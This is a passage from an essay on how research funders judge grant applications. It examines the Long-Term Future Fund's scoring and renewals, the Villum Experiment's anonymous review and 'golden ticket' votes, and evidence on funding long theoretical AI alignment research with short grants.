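The evaluators later combined this evidence into a score. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh explain in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) that one evaluator investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold. The fund raised this threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023, as applications improved and money ran short. A threshold of 2.5 would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022.

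Evaluators mainly used the scores to show how likely a grant was to deserve funding, and they scored carefully only near the threshold. A score of 4 therefore did not mean twice the expected benefit of a score of 2.

Averaging can also exclude the long shots that hits-based giving is supposed to find. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 average 2.7, while three scores of 3 average 3.0. At a threshold of 2.9, the fund would reject an application that one evaluator loved and support one that all three found lukewarm. Some evaluators had noticed a similar problem with voting in 2019. They switched to a system in which each evaluator could assign part of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the grant. The change added one grant and removed another, so the voting rule seems to have mattered less than the choice of voters.

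Evaluators explicitly estimated costs and benefits for only some decisions. In 2023, one evaluator guessed that colleagues made such estimates for 5–20% of grants. Another had made them for whole categories, such as independent researchers, and used rules of thumb for individual cases. A third usually compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If the application cost three times as much, the evaluator asked whether three such grants would be better.

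With invented numbers, that comparison might work like this for Nadia, the hypothetical physicist who asked for $34,000. Suppose a grant at the threshold costs $17,000 and has a 4% chance of going to somebody who proves to be very good. Nadia's grant would cost as much as two of these, which together offer about an 8% chance of finding such a person. If the evaluator puts her chance of proving very good at 10%, the fund should support her.

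The fund can use the same comparison to decide whether to renew Nadia's grant. On the earlier assumptions for such newcomers, six months without checkable output would lower the estimate to about 6%, and the fund should stop funding her. If her work were theoretical and slow, the estimate would fall only to 9.5%, and the fund should continue. If donations then fell sharply and a threshold grant offered 6% rather than 4%, she would need 12% and would lose her funding even though her research had not changed. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on whether her chance is 7% or 10%, and neither a blog post nor a reference can establish which it is.

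### Where the threshold lay

Parikh ranked six months of applications by score, and Zhang combined real applications into fictional ones for different budgets, to show donors what their money would buy. Each row below gives an example that the fund would support with that row's budget but probably not with the budget in the row above.

| Budget for six months | Approximate threshold | Fictional application | Cost |
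|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year of independent research by a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science | $55,000 |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models | $120,000 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior safety researcher | $75,000 |
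| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate to move into theoretical alignment research, after an earlier training grant without substantial results | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution | $40,000 |

The fourth case is the most useful for understanding renewal. Under the threshold that applied until November 2022, a disappointing first grant did not rule out a second. A few months later, the same person would not have received the second grant. Because the threshold changed with donations, researchers accepting a first grant could not know how good their results would have to be to get another.

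Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant: a student or recent graduate of a highly selective university who has joined relevant reading groups and seems more capable than average, but has no exceptional achievements. The applicant wants six to twelve months of funding for a project that excites a fairly prominent mentor but not the evaluators. The median application of this kind would have been just above the old threshold of 2.0 and a little below 2.5. So a mentor's enthusiasm helped but did not replace the evaluators' own opinion of the project, whereas other researchers' support had done so for Turner.

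By November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's borderline applicants looked much more accomplished than Flexman and Lummis had in 2019. A new fictionalised list from the fund included a researcher with papers at major machine learning venues who wanted $60,000 for six months of independent work on deception in language models. Another published researcher, with a full-time job in industry, asked for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs. The descriptions are composites, and the fund was using the list to attract donations, so they may flatter the applicants. The list shows roughly where the threshold was, but it doesn't explain individual decisions, and one reader complained that it did not reveal which applications the fund had accepted.

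### Whether talent alone justifies a grant

Some applicants near the threshold were talented but had unconvincing plans. In a public exchange with one of the evaluators, a commenter argued that the fund should support anybody above a certain level of talent and worry less about the project. The commenter said this would save evaluators time and stop them from rejecting projects that made sense to the applicant but not to them, since such rejections could make everyone in the field think alike. The commenter also pointed out that academic reviewers have rejected work that later won Nobel Prizes, even though they judge finished papers and have more time and seniority than the fund's evaluators did.

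The evaluator replied that the Long-Term Future Fund already gave talent a lot of weight and sometimes supported a person whose project it found less exciting. For example, in 2020 the fund gave Mrinank Sharma $9,798 for research on COVID-19 restrictions, which Bergal thought was unlikely to have strong effects on the long-term future. She wanted to help him, a promising machine learning researcher committed to AI safety, build credibility. But the evaluator opposed using talent as the only test, arguing that poor work in a young field can put off able newcomers and attract more poor work. The commenter thought people would forget poor work.

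The Nobel examples show that experts misjudge projects, but not that they are better at judging talent, especially when they infer it from the same references and conversations. The evaluator's case for harm is also weak. It rested partly on cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, which mainstream scientists distrust for reasons beyond the quality of its early research. A more practical reason to consider the project is that if a fund pays for talent alone, the evaluator deciding on renewal has no plan to compare the results with.

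### Applicants whom other funders rejected

A funder that learns little about its applicants also risks adverse selection, in which people whom other funders rejected for good but undisclosed reasons accumulate in its applicant pool. Suppose 100 applications look equally good on paper, but 40 have a hidden flaw. The first funder makes enquiries and rejects 30 of the flawed ones, along with ten good ones by mistake. All 40 rejected applicants then go to a second funder. It would expect 60% of them to be good based on the forms, but only 25% are.

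Zhang collected anonymised cases of this kind in *Select examples of adverse selection* (2023). One academic described their proposed line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common. Other applicants had shown signs of dishonesty, which can include plagiarism or faked data. Several donors told an evaluator they had supported projects because they were sure the fund would do so too, only more slowly, but the fund had already rejected some of those projects.

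Past grants gave the fund another kind of private information, which a new funder seeing only a promising application would lack. Perhaps the most common reason on Zhang's list was that the fund had paid for an applicant's research before and found the results too mediocre to justify more. In another case, a former grantee had sent no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation.

A rejection can also mislead other funders. Zhang once hesitated over an applicant with a few worrying signs, and another funder made the grant in the meantime, apparently without doing the same checks. None of the worries came true. Most rejections weren't prompted by such worries, and the usual reason was that evaluators thought the expected benefit was too small for the cost. When the threshold was 2.9, an applicant who scored 2.7 could be better than many people the fund had supported a year earlier,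 so a second funder would be wrong to treat the rejection as a warning.

Funders should put more effort into checking grants when the worst ones could do more harm. A commenter from Manifund imagined 100 projects, with one worth +1,000, four worth −100 each and the rest worth nothing. A funder who supports all of them gains 600 overall. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, the same policy loses 1,000 and screening becomes essential. The commenter thought the first case was closer to reality, and had checked with other funders on only about two of Manifund's first 20 grants.

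Funders could address this by talking to one another, and the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing so fairly regularly for about a year. One critic objected that subjective opinions would spread through a private network, where the applicant could not answer them. Zhang agreed that funders should be more reluctant to share doubts about competence than concerns about character. If five funders all defer to the same evaluator, an applicant who approaches all five effectively has one chance, so sharing facts, such as whether a grantee ever sent a report, seems safer than sharing judgments.

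### How the grants turned out

The most detailed public check on the fund's judgement is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere looked at 23 grants worth $803,650 in total, at least two years after the fund made them. He judged that six had done better than expected, five had done as well as expected, three had done less well than hoped and three had been unsuccessful. He found too little information to rate the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The share of grants that met or beat expectations was therefore 48% if all the unrated grants failed and 74% if they all succeeded.

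These ratings are rough. Sempere mostly searched the internet, consulted few people and had no comparison group of rejected applicants. He also had ties to the fund, which had given him $41,337 for independent research in 2020 and had earlier funded Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The success rate first disappointed him, but he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Poor judgement would also produce many failures, so one would need to know how valuable the successes were to tell the two apart.

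Even the clearest success was hard to judge. Robert Miles received $39,000 in 2019 to make videos about AI alignment. His channel had been getting about 20,000 views per video, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this better than expected, but said the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change.

Unpublished researchers usually have no such numbers. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no visible output had failed. When he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to follow or hard to find. An evaluator deciding on a renewal could easily make the same mistake, and would have less than two years of work to look at.

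Sempere also found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. He gave no figures, but the finding supports judging applicants by samples of their work, such as Turner's posts and Sharkey's preliminary research, rather than by general impressions of promise. But applicants must then do the first piece of work unpaid, which not everybody can afford.

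Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) gave the Long-Term Future Fund a top rating and assigned it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. One of the main reasons was the quality of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants, which is relevant to what the next donation would buy but is weak evidence of how well earlier grants had worked. The fund's evaluators reported in 2023 that grants for learning new skills often seemed useful, and they were preparing a fuller review, mostly with outside groups.

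Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but published only two, because he could be wrong and a public verdict might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. Some of the fund's evaluators read the full version and found it at least somewhat useful, but other funders had to judge the same researchers without it.

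## The Villum Experiment: anonymous applications and one reviewer's vote

Reviewers for the Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for unconventional research ideas, don't learn applicants' names, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's evaluators tried to find out as much as they could about each applicant. The Villum Foundation, one of Denmark's largest private funders of science, started the programme in 2017. The programme's grants aren't individual grants in the sense used so far, because the grantees work at Danish universities and research institutions. But its reviewers also have to judge ideas with little evidence behind them yet, and several researchers have studied how they do it.

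### Who can apply

Researchers of any nationality and age can apply if they work in the natural or technical sciences. The 2025 call, Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, excludes health research and commercial projects. A grant pays up to DKK 2 million (about €268,000) over up to two years for salaries, equipment, travel and materials, according to the programme's main page, Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment*. The limit may have risen since, because Zeiss (2025) reports a grant of DKK 2,499,967 in *DANDRITE Group Leader Taro Kitazawa awarded Villum Experiment grant*. Past grantees have investigated whether plants can grow on methane and whether the building blocks of life can form where a glacier crushes the rock beneath it.

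The programme became so popular that the foundation worried about wasting applicants' time and overloading reviewers. So in 2025 it first asked for short expressions of interest, received 1,207, and drew lots for 350 places in the full competition. It computed the draw from the project titles with a public algorithm, so anyone can check the result.

If about 50 people win grants, the success rate is 14% among the 350 people drawn in the lottery but only 4% among the 1,207 who sent a short expression of interest. The lottery doesn't improve anybody's overall chance, but it spares 857 people from writing a full proposal. It also reduces the average number of proposals per reviewer from 172 to 50, since three of the panel's 21 members read each one. The actual reduction is smaller because not everybody who sent an expression of interest would have written a full proposal. An earlier round had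 only 305 applications, according to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment*, an announcement of 51 new grants.

### How the panel decides

Applicants remove their names from the proposal and budget, including the file names and metadata. They send their CVs and support letters separately, and the panel never sees them. The reviewers have no connection to Danish research, which makes them less likely to guess who wrote a proposal. They score each proposal on its originality, its potential impact and how well it fits the programme's aim of promoting unconventional ideas, and they do not discuss the proposals with one another.

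The foundation then ranks the proposals by score. Each reviewer also has one decisive vote per round, often called a golden ticket, which gives a proposal the highest priority whatever the other two reviewers thought of it. Next, staff and a scientific committee look at the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants, but only to check that they have roughly the right expertise. As of the 2025 call, nobody had failed this check. The board makes the final decision about six months after the application.

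A golden ticket almost guarantees a grant. In an early description of the programme, Villum Foundation said the board would need strong arguments to reject a proposal that had one. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, an evidence review that drew partly on an interview with the foundation, reports that 31% of grants in one cycle were awarded by golden ticket. In a round of 50 grants, that would be about 16 of the 21 available tickets. Some of those proposals might have won on their scores anyway, so the tickets probably changed fewer decisions than that.

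### Why the foundation hides names

A reviewer who is unsure about a strange idea can judge the applicant's publications and university instead. Hiding the applicant's name prevents this, and the foundation hopes it also frees researchers to propose something unrelated to their past work.

There is some evidence that names influence reviewers. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* describes a Spanish study in which reviewers changed their evaluations once they could see who had applied. It also cites the Villum Experiment as an attempt to avoid this. Hultgren et al. (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, found that applicants for a young scientists' award had less of an advantage from being at a prestigious institution when reviewers couldn't see where applicants worked.

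Anonymous review can remove bias from the reading of proposals and still leave some groups less successful than others. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, analysed 2,041 Villum applications from 2017 to 2021 and found that women were slightly less likely to succeed, mainly in the life sciences. The gap disappeared when they accounted for differences between disciplines and the shortage of highly experienced women.

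### Why one reviewer can override the others

Averaging scores can exclude long shots, as it could at the Long-Term Future Fund. This is because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, according to *Choose Your Moments*, a paper on scientific risk-taking.

Suppose three reviewers each give proposal A a score of 6 out of 10, while proposal B gets 9, 5 and 4. Both average 6, so if the funding threshold is 6.5, the foundation rejects both. With golden tickets, the reviewer who gave B a 9 can get it funded anyway, but no reviewer is likely to use their only ticket on A.

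There are two reasons to prefer B. One is that the enthusiast may know something the others don't. Suppose B is worth 9 if the enthusiast is right and 4.5, the average of the other two scores, if not. B is better than A if the enthusiast is right more than one time in three. Averaging the scores amounts to assuming that each reviewer is equally likely to be right, so the golden ticket improves on averaging only if reviewers use their votes when they have better information than their colleagues.

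The other reason is that a breakthrough may be worth far more than its score suggests. If a solid project like A is worth 5, and B is worth 100 if the enthusiast is right and nothing otherwise, B is the better choice when the enthusiast is right more than one time in twenty. This is hits-based giving again, and it can justify funding B even when the enthusiast is usually wrong.

### What grantees reported

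In *Risk-taking and research funding: The case of the Villum Experiment* (2026), Carter Bloch and three colleagues used interviews and surveys to examine how the programme's grantees perceived risk. This design can show whether researchers think the programme lets them take risks, but not whether the decisive vote picks better projects than another rule would. Testing that would require following comparable proposals that the foundation rejected or chose in a different way.

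*Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023), an earlier interview study, found that grantees spontaneously contrasted the Villum grant with ordinary funding, which they enjoyed less. According to Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, the 24 interviewees associated ordinary grants with conservatism and control, and the Villum grant with creativity and flexibility. They also agreed that anonymous review doesn't suit every project.

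All 24 had won a grant, and the Villum Foundation paid for the wider research project. Their enthusiasm is still useful evidence of what using the money was like, but much of it may come from the grant's loose conditions rather than from how reviewers chose them. A funder could offer the same freedom to people it chose by reading their CVs.

### A test of the lone supporter

In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, published in September 2026, Haining Wang of Indiana University tested the idea that a lone supporter has spotted something the other reviewers missed. Several funders have an interest in the answer, including the US National Science Foundation, which has proposed golden-ticket trials. Wang used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference that publishes its reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects.

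The rejected proposals matter because a golden ticket is for proposals that would otherwise fail. An earlier study of disagreement among grant reviewers, which Wang discusses, found no link with later citations, but it covered only the 227 funded projects out of 2,063 proposals. Proposals with one enthusiast and two sceptics would mostly have been among the 1,836 rejected.

Wang's main sample had 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020. Wang compared several rules for choosing a few more papers that the conference could have accepted each year. The outcome was each paper's citation percentile, its rank by citations over about two years among papers submitted the same year.

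To imitate a golden ticket, Wang looked for papers with a large gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Proposal B, with scores of 9, 5 and 4, has a gap of 4. A proposal with 8, 7 and 3 has the same average and the same variance (how far the scores spread around the average), but a gap of only 1, because the reviewer who disagrees with the other two is a critic. Wang also tried ranking papers by variance, which treats a lone critic and a lone supporter alike.

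The results below are for accepting 10% more papers each year, or 686 extra papers in total. A lottery among all the rejected papers would score zero.

| Rule for choosing extra papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Greatest variance | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
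| Lone supporter | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores did better than choosing those with a lone supporter, by 7.75 points (interval 4.35 to 11.09). The highest single score did well mainly because papers with one high score tend to have high averages too, and its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average.

In the comparison closest to the choice between A and B, Wang paired papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference in citations was 0.17 points, with an interval of −2.60 to 2.76. A single favourable reviewer therefore added little or nothing to what the average already showed.

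### How far the result applies to real golden tickets

Nobody in Wang's data used a golden ticket. A Villum reviewer reads about 50 proposals and can choose only one, so the vote is probably a stronger endorsement than a high score. Wang's rule also counts reviewers who give high scores to everything. Wang couldn't correct for this because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for every paper. A reviewer with a golden ticket may also know things that a score doesn't show, such as that the other two reviewers have misunderstood the method.

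The test also suits the first argument for proposal B better than the second. A percentile can't exceed 100, so if one chosen paper in a hundred founded a new field instead of ending up at the 60th percentile, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. Wang acknowledges that a result about the average doesn't settle what happens among the rare successes that golden tickets are supposed to find.

Wang also lacked citation records for many of the rejected papers, finding them for 69.8% overall but for only 55–61% of those from 2022 onwards. The runners-up stayed ahead under three different assumptions about the missing data. Without any such assumption, the lone-supporter rule could be anywhere from about 31 points worse than a lottery to 30 points better. With half as many extra places, the data were too imprecise for Wang to conclude that this rule and a lottery were practically equivalent.

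Wang also discusses studies with more favourable findings about reviewer disagreement. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that papers submitted to the same conference with more inconsistent scores later had more citations, even among those rejected. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, and their projects did not do significantly worse in the short term. This suggests that a well-informed person can sometimes use disagreement sensibly, but it doesn't show that the directors did better than they would have by following the reviewers' average score.

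Wang's result still gives a funder with money for five more grants a good reason to consider the next five proposals on its list first. The Villum Foundation could test the alternative by following its golden-ticket projects and the runners-up they displaced. If outcomes vary as much as they did in Wang's data, the foundation would need about 180 projects in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.75 points. At 16 golden tickets a year, that would take 11 years.

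### What a small fund could use

A fund for individuals would lose more by hiding names than the Villum Foundation does. Every Villum applicant has an institution's backing, which may be why the final check of CVs has never disqualified anyone. Nadia, the hypothetical independent researcher, has no institution, and without her blog post and references her evaluator would have only a short plan to judge. Alignment research is also a small field, so an evaluator might recognise her from the plan anyway.

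But a fund could hide names for the first reading only. One evaluator would score the plan without knowing who wrote it, and a colleague would then read the references and score the application again. Applicants the fund doesn't know would get one reading on equal terms. The fund could also compare the two scores to see how much it relies on knowing people, which the Long-Term Future Fund never measured.

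Having three reviewers read every proposal would take a lot of evaluators' time. At the Long-Term Future Fund, three one-hour readings of each of the 878 applications in the year to March 2023 would have taken 2,634 of the roughly 3,000 evaluator hours, leaving about 25 minutes per application for references, budgets and everything else. Adding two readers only for the 100 applications nearest the threshold, where another opinion is most likely to change the decision, would take 200 hours.

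The golden ticket takes almost no extra resources, but it only makes sense where several people score the same application. When one evaluator investigates and the others mostly accept the result, that evaluator already has something close to a golden ticket for every application. A limit of one per round would then restrain enthusiasts more than it helped them.

The Villum timetable would suit Nadia badly, because a six-month wait would cost her $30,000 in living expenses, almost as much as the grant she wants. An early lottery would at least give most applicants a quick answer, and other funders would have no reason to think less of those who lost. But a fund that rejected 71% of applicants at random, as the foundation did in 2025, could expect to reject 71% of the best ones too.

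Anonymity doesn't help with renewals, because the evaluator has to look at what a particular person did with the last grant. A golden ticket could still help someone like Nadia get renewed if one evaluator has read her notebook and the others know only that she hasn't published anything.

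## Long theoretical research paid for in short grants

An evaluator can only judge a renewal by what the researcher did with the last grant, and a theorist may have little to show that others can check. John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy are independent researchers who have each spent years on one agenda in alignment theory. The Long-Term Future Fund supported both more than once, long before either agenda had produced a definite answer.

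| Date | Researcher | Amount | Length | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Wentworth | $30,000 | Not stated | Build a theory of abstraction |
| May 2021 (paid in April) | Wentworth | $35,000 | Not stated | Develop tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Late 2021 | Wentworth | $50,000 | 6 months | General research |
| September 2022 | Wentworth | $180,000 | 12 months | Apply natural abstraction |
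| November 2020 | Kosoy | $100,000 | Not stated | Create a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment |
| April 2023 | Kosoy | $100,000 | 24 months, half her stipend | Continue the same agenda |

### Wentworth's four grants

Habryka (2019) recommended the first grant for Wentworth's theory of abstraction, which concerns how a mind drops most of the details of something and keeps the useful ones. Wentworth planned to check the theory against real-world systems while developing it. He had recently attended a summer programme at MIRI, an alignment nonprofit, where researchers liked the directions he proposed. One of Habryka's main reasons was that several leading researchers had engaged seriously with the ideas Wentworth posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for technical discussion.

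The second grant, described in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), paid for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world itself makes some concepts useful to almost any mind that tries to predict it. A box of gas contains far too many molecules to track, but predicting whether it will burst takes only a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. An alien or an AI system would probably find the same shortcut, because the movements of individual molecules make almost no difference outside the box.

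If the same is true of trees, people and human values, a capable AI may form concepts close to ours without being taught. Its developers could then look for the right concept inside the AI and make it the AI's goal. If the hypothesis is false, the AI may think in terms that have no human equivalent.

Evan Hubinger, who wrote the fund's explanation, found the work very exciting, although he didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much about whether AI would share human concepts by default. Five of the six evaluators scored the application, and four gave it the maximum.

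The third grant was not tied to a specific project. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues write in *December 2021* that Hubinger thought Wentworth was experienced enough for open-ended research. But the evaluators passed the grant to a private donor because they believed at the time that general research might include work a charity couldn't fund. Such legal caution gives researchers a reason to describe their work as a series of narrow projects, even when an evaluator would be willing to fund something broader.

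The fourth grant was for a full year, at $15,000 a month instead of about $8,300. The fund's confidence in Wentworth had already helped Aysajan Eziz, who received $45,000 in late 2021 for a nine-month apprenticeship with him, although Habryka knew little about Eziz.

John Wentworth's research agenda was too large to finish in six months. In *The Plan*, he proposed to sort out fundamental confusions about agency and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. His median estimate of the time left before artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was 10–15 years, or 20 to 30 consecutive six-month grants. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he reports that the plan has changed little over the past few years. He still wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a good goal among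 them and redirect the AI towards it.

One important advance came around the end of 2023, four years after the first grant, which is about the length of a single R01. Until then, Wentworth's mathematics had not handled approximation well. Suppose two people each watch 500 different flips of the same bent coin. Both can learn how bent it is, and that is all one person's flips can tell them about the other's. But one may estimate 59% heads and the other 61%, so a theory that requires their answers to match exactly won't apply. Wentworth considers the problem basically solved by natural latents, a framework he developed with David Lorell. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists their paper on it among the field's outputs and estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in the area.

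Wentworth then turned to the gap between theory and practice, hoping eventually to build a product and learn from its users. In 2024, he and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. One critic, who had stopped following the details that summer, thought they were making much less progress than they believed. The critic compared them to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon had accused of leaping to general principles too quickly. Even after four grants and several years, informed readers could disagree about whether the research was working.

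### Kosoy's two grants

Kosoy's agenda uses learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data and how quickly. She wants to describe general AI precisely enough to prove things about how it will behave and whether it will do what its users want. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), Habryka didn't fully understand the agenda when he recommended her first grant, so he relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers were strongly positive. Not all of them thought it was the most promising approach to alignment, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing.

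Habryka had some evidence of his own. Kosoy had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the AI Alignment Forum, and he had learned from some of her earlier research and her criticism of other people's. He was more excited about this grant than any other that round, and it accounted for more than a quarter of the round's money.

When Kosoy applied again in 2023, Habryka still hadn't engaged much with the central theory. He found it technically dense and knew nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He guessed that the research would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but he was deferring to others so much that he didn't particularly trust his guess.

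This time MIRI paid the other half of Kosoy's stipend. That is stronger evidence than a letter of recommendation from MIRI, because MIRI gave up money it could have spent on its own staff. Splitting the stipend also made a two-year grant affordable for the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid $50,000 a year, less than a third of what it had given Wentworth for his last year.

### Renewing on trust

Hubinger said he would have supported Wentworth's second grant even if the project hadn't excited him. He thought researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so they could pursue ideas others found unpromising. Habryka reasoned similarly in 2023, when he recommended $220,000 for another year of research by Alex Turner. Habryka disagreed with most of the directions Turner had chosen, but Turner had repeatedly found more in them than he expected. He counted the grants to Turner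 among the best the fund had made in recent years.

This kind of tenure is a good way to handle the difficulty of judging slow work, since an evaluator who can't tell whether a theory will succeed may still be able to tell whether the theorist thinks well. But a tenured professor also has a continuing salary. Wentworth's grant, which came several months after Hubinger made this argument, let him choose his subject but lasted only six months.

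Tegan McCaslin's renewals depended more on what she had written. Habryka had promised to read her research carefully if she applied again after her first grant in April 2019. Seven months later, he recommended another $40,000 after seeing early drafts and hearing from researchers who had worked with her. The evaluator of her third application, for $80,401, had read her finished report comparing primate and bird brains and skimmed a draft comparing biological evolution with machine learning. The evaluator liked her ambitious questions but thought both projects had too few data points for strong conclusions.

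The same evaluator worried that people who work alone for years can drift away from what the field needs, get little feedback, and find few readers even for good work, because no organisation passes it around. McCaslin seemed to have avoided the drift, and the evaluator advised her to post more unfinished work to get more feedback and readers. This would also help whoever decides on the next grant.

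Wentworth and Kosoy both continued their research under this system, so their histories can't show how often it fails. If the fund had turned down an equally good theorist after six months, the rejection would not appear in the public reports. Both researchers also had many public posts and supporters at MIRI before their first grants, which most newcomers lack. Wentworth's first two grants were 17 months apart, and $30,000 spread over that time is less than $1,800 a month, so he probably had other money to live on. It is also unknown whether a five-year grant in 2019 would have helped him find natural latents sooner or led him to spend longer on a dead end.

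### The fund's renewal policy

In December 2020, someone asked the Long-Term Future Fund's evaluators why they had renewed so few grants to individuals. The questioner worried that people would do a few months of independent research and then return to safer work in universities or established organisations.

Adam Gleave replied that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the researcher had made strong progress and independent work was still the best option for them. Robert Miles and Joe Collman had just received renewals. Gleave expected most grants not to be renewals, because many paid for a career change or a single project. He confirmed that, under hits-based giving, the bar tended to be higher for a renewal than for a first grant.

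The evaluators disagreed about whether people should work independently for long. Gleave thought it was hard to do great research alone, and preferred to help organisations grow. He said flourishing communities of independent researchers might change his mind. Others, including Asya Bergal, were keener to fund independent work. One participant pointed out that the founders of the existing alignment organisations had no mentors in the field.

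Adam Shimi met enough of Gleave's standard for Gleave to support giving him $60,000 for a year. Shimi had a doctorate, spoke with Hubinger for about an hour a week and wanted to join an organisation eventually, but the pandemic had made jobs hard to find. A theorist who wanted to stay independent would have met less of Gleave's standard, so whether a grant was renewed could depend on which evaluator assessed it.

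Habryka wanted the fund to resemble an early investor, with other funders taking over once a project was established, which works only if there is a later funder. The evaluators sometimes forwarded applications but had no systematic way to find grantees their next source of funding, and Habryka admitted that they had no great solution.

### When a grantee must have results

To avoid a gap in funding, a researcher has to apply well before the current grant runs out. Bergal reported in 2023 that the fund took a mean of 54 days to decide. If writing up the results and the application takes another week, a researcher on a six-month grant of about 182 days has to stop and write after 121 days, or about four months. On a twelve-month grant, that point comes after 304 days, or ten months.

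| | Six-month grants | Twelve-month grants |
|---|---|---|
| Research done before the first renewal application | 4 months | 10 months |
| Research done before the second | 10 months | 22 months |
| Applications for renewal in the first 22 months | 4 | 2 |

The first renewal is the hardest for someone on six-month grants. By the second renewal, the evaluator can look at ten months of work, including what the researcher did while waiting for the first renewal decision. Shorter grants therefore do the most harm to researchers who are new to a funder and have no earlier results to show.

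The 54-day figure leaves out the time it takes to get paid. At Coefficient Giving in 2024, the median for individuals was 22 days. If payment takes that long, the researcher has to start writing the next application after 99 days. One applicant to Lightspeed Grants in 2023 heard within a week that they would get money, but was still waiting for it two months later. The calculation also assumes rolling applications, which the Long-Term Future Fund adopted in mid-2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). Quarterly deadlines can add months to the wait.

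Four months is long enough for a competent researcher to replicate a published experiment, test a method on an existing model, build a software tool or write a useful literature review. In 2021, Gleave recommended $14,125 for three months to build a tool for finding the parts of a neural network that work together, and planned to renew the grant if the results were promising. Joseph Bloom received six months' funding in February 2023 to study how a small AI model makes decisions. He already had a first result, and Anthropic's researchers mentioned his work in their May update.

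Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years. By the end, he and his colleagues had used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces, to find parts of language models that people could readily interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic published similar research around the same time, and Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the fund's grantees in this area. A senior researcher strongly disputed Zhang's praise, arguing that only Anthropic's version had enough evidence for others to build on, but an evaluator could still see that Smith's team had produced something.

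Smith also changed subject between grants. His January 2022 grant was for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, and his September grant was for studying how rewards during training shape an AI's values. Six-month grants suit such changes because each application can propose whatever looks best at the time.

A theorist may spend the first four months of a grant discovering that a definition doesn't work. This can be progress, but it looks much like no progress to anybody who hasn't tried the definition. Proofs are easier to check, since an expert can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but Kosoy's case suggests that an evaluator also needs to know whether those assumptions are relevant to future AI. Wentworth's 2021 grant partly avoided this difficulty, because tools for testing a hypothesis are more tangible than the hypothesis itself.

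### How short grants affected researchers

In a public discussion in 2023, several people with experience of grants described their effects. One said that decisions and payments were so slow that someone on a one-year grant had to plan their work to have something to show after about six months. This is much earlier than the ten months calculated above. The difference could come from fixed deadlines, late payments or a wish to leave some spare time.

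Another grantee left grant funding largely because they wanted job security, and had often heard the same complaint from other grantees. They said even two-year grants would be a huge improvement. A safety researcher misjudged how much money was available, applied late, was rejected, and had to stop working on safety for a while. They said they could cope with an uncertain income if they had about six months' notice that they wouldn't get the next grant.

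Only the first of these accounts is about the choice of research, and it doesn't describe a specific problem that someone stopped working on. The evidence that insecurity drives some people into jobs is better. It is less clear whether this is a loss, because some evaluators wanted their grantees to take jobs. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated Bloom's application, encouraged him to apply to safety organisations because he thought people were generally more productive there.

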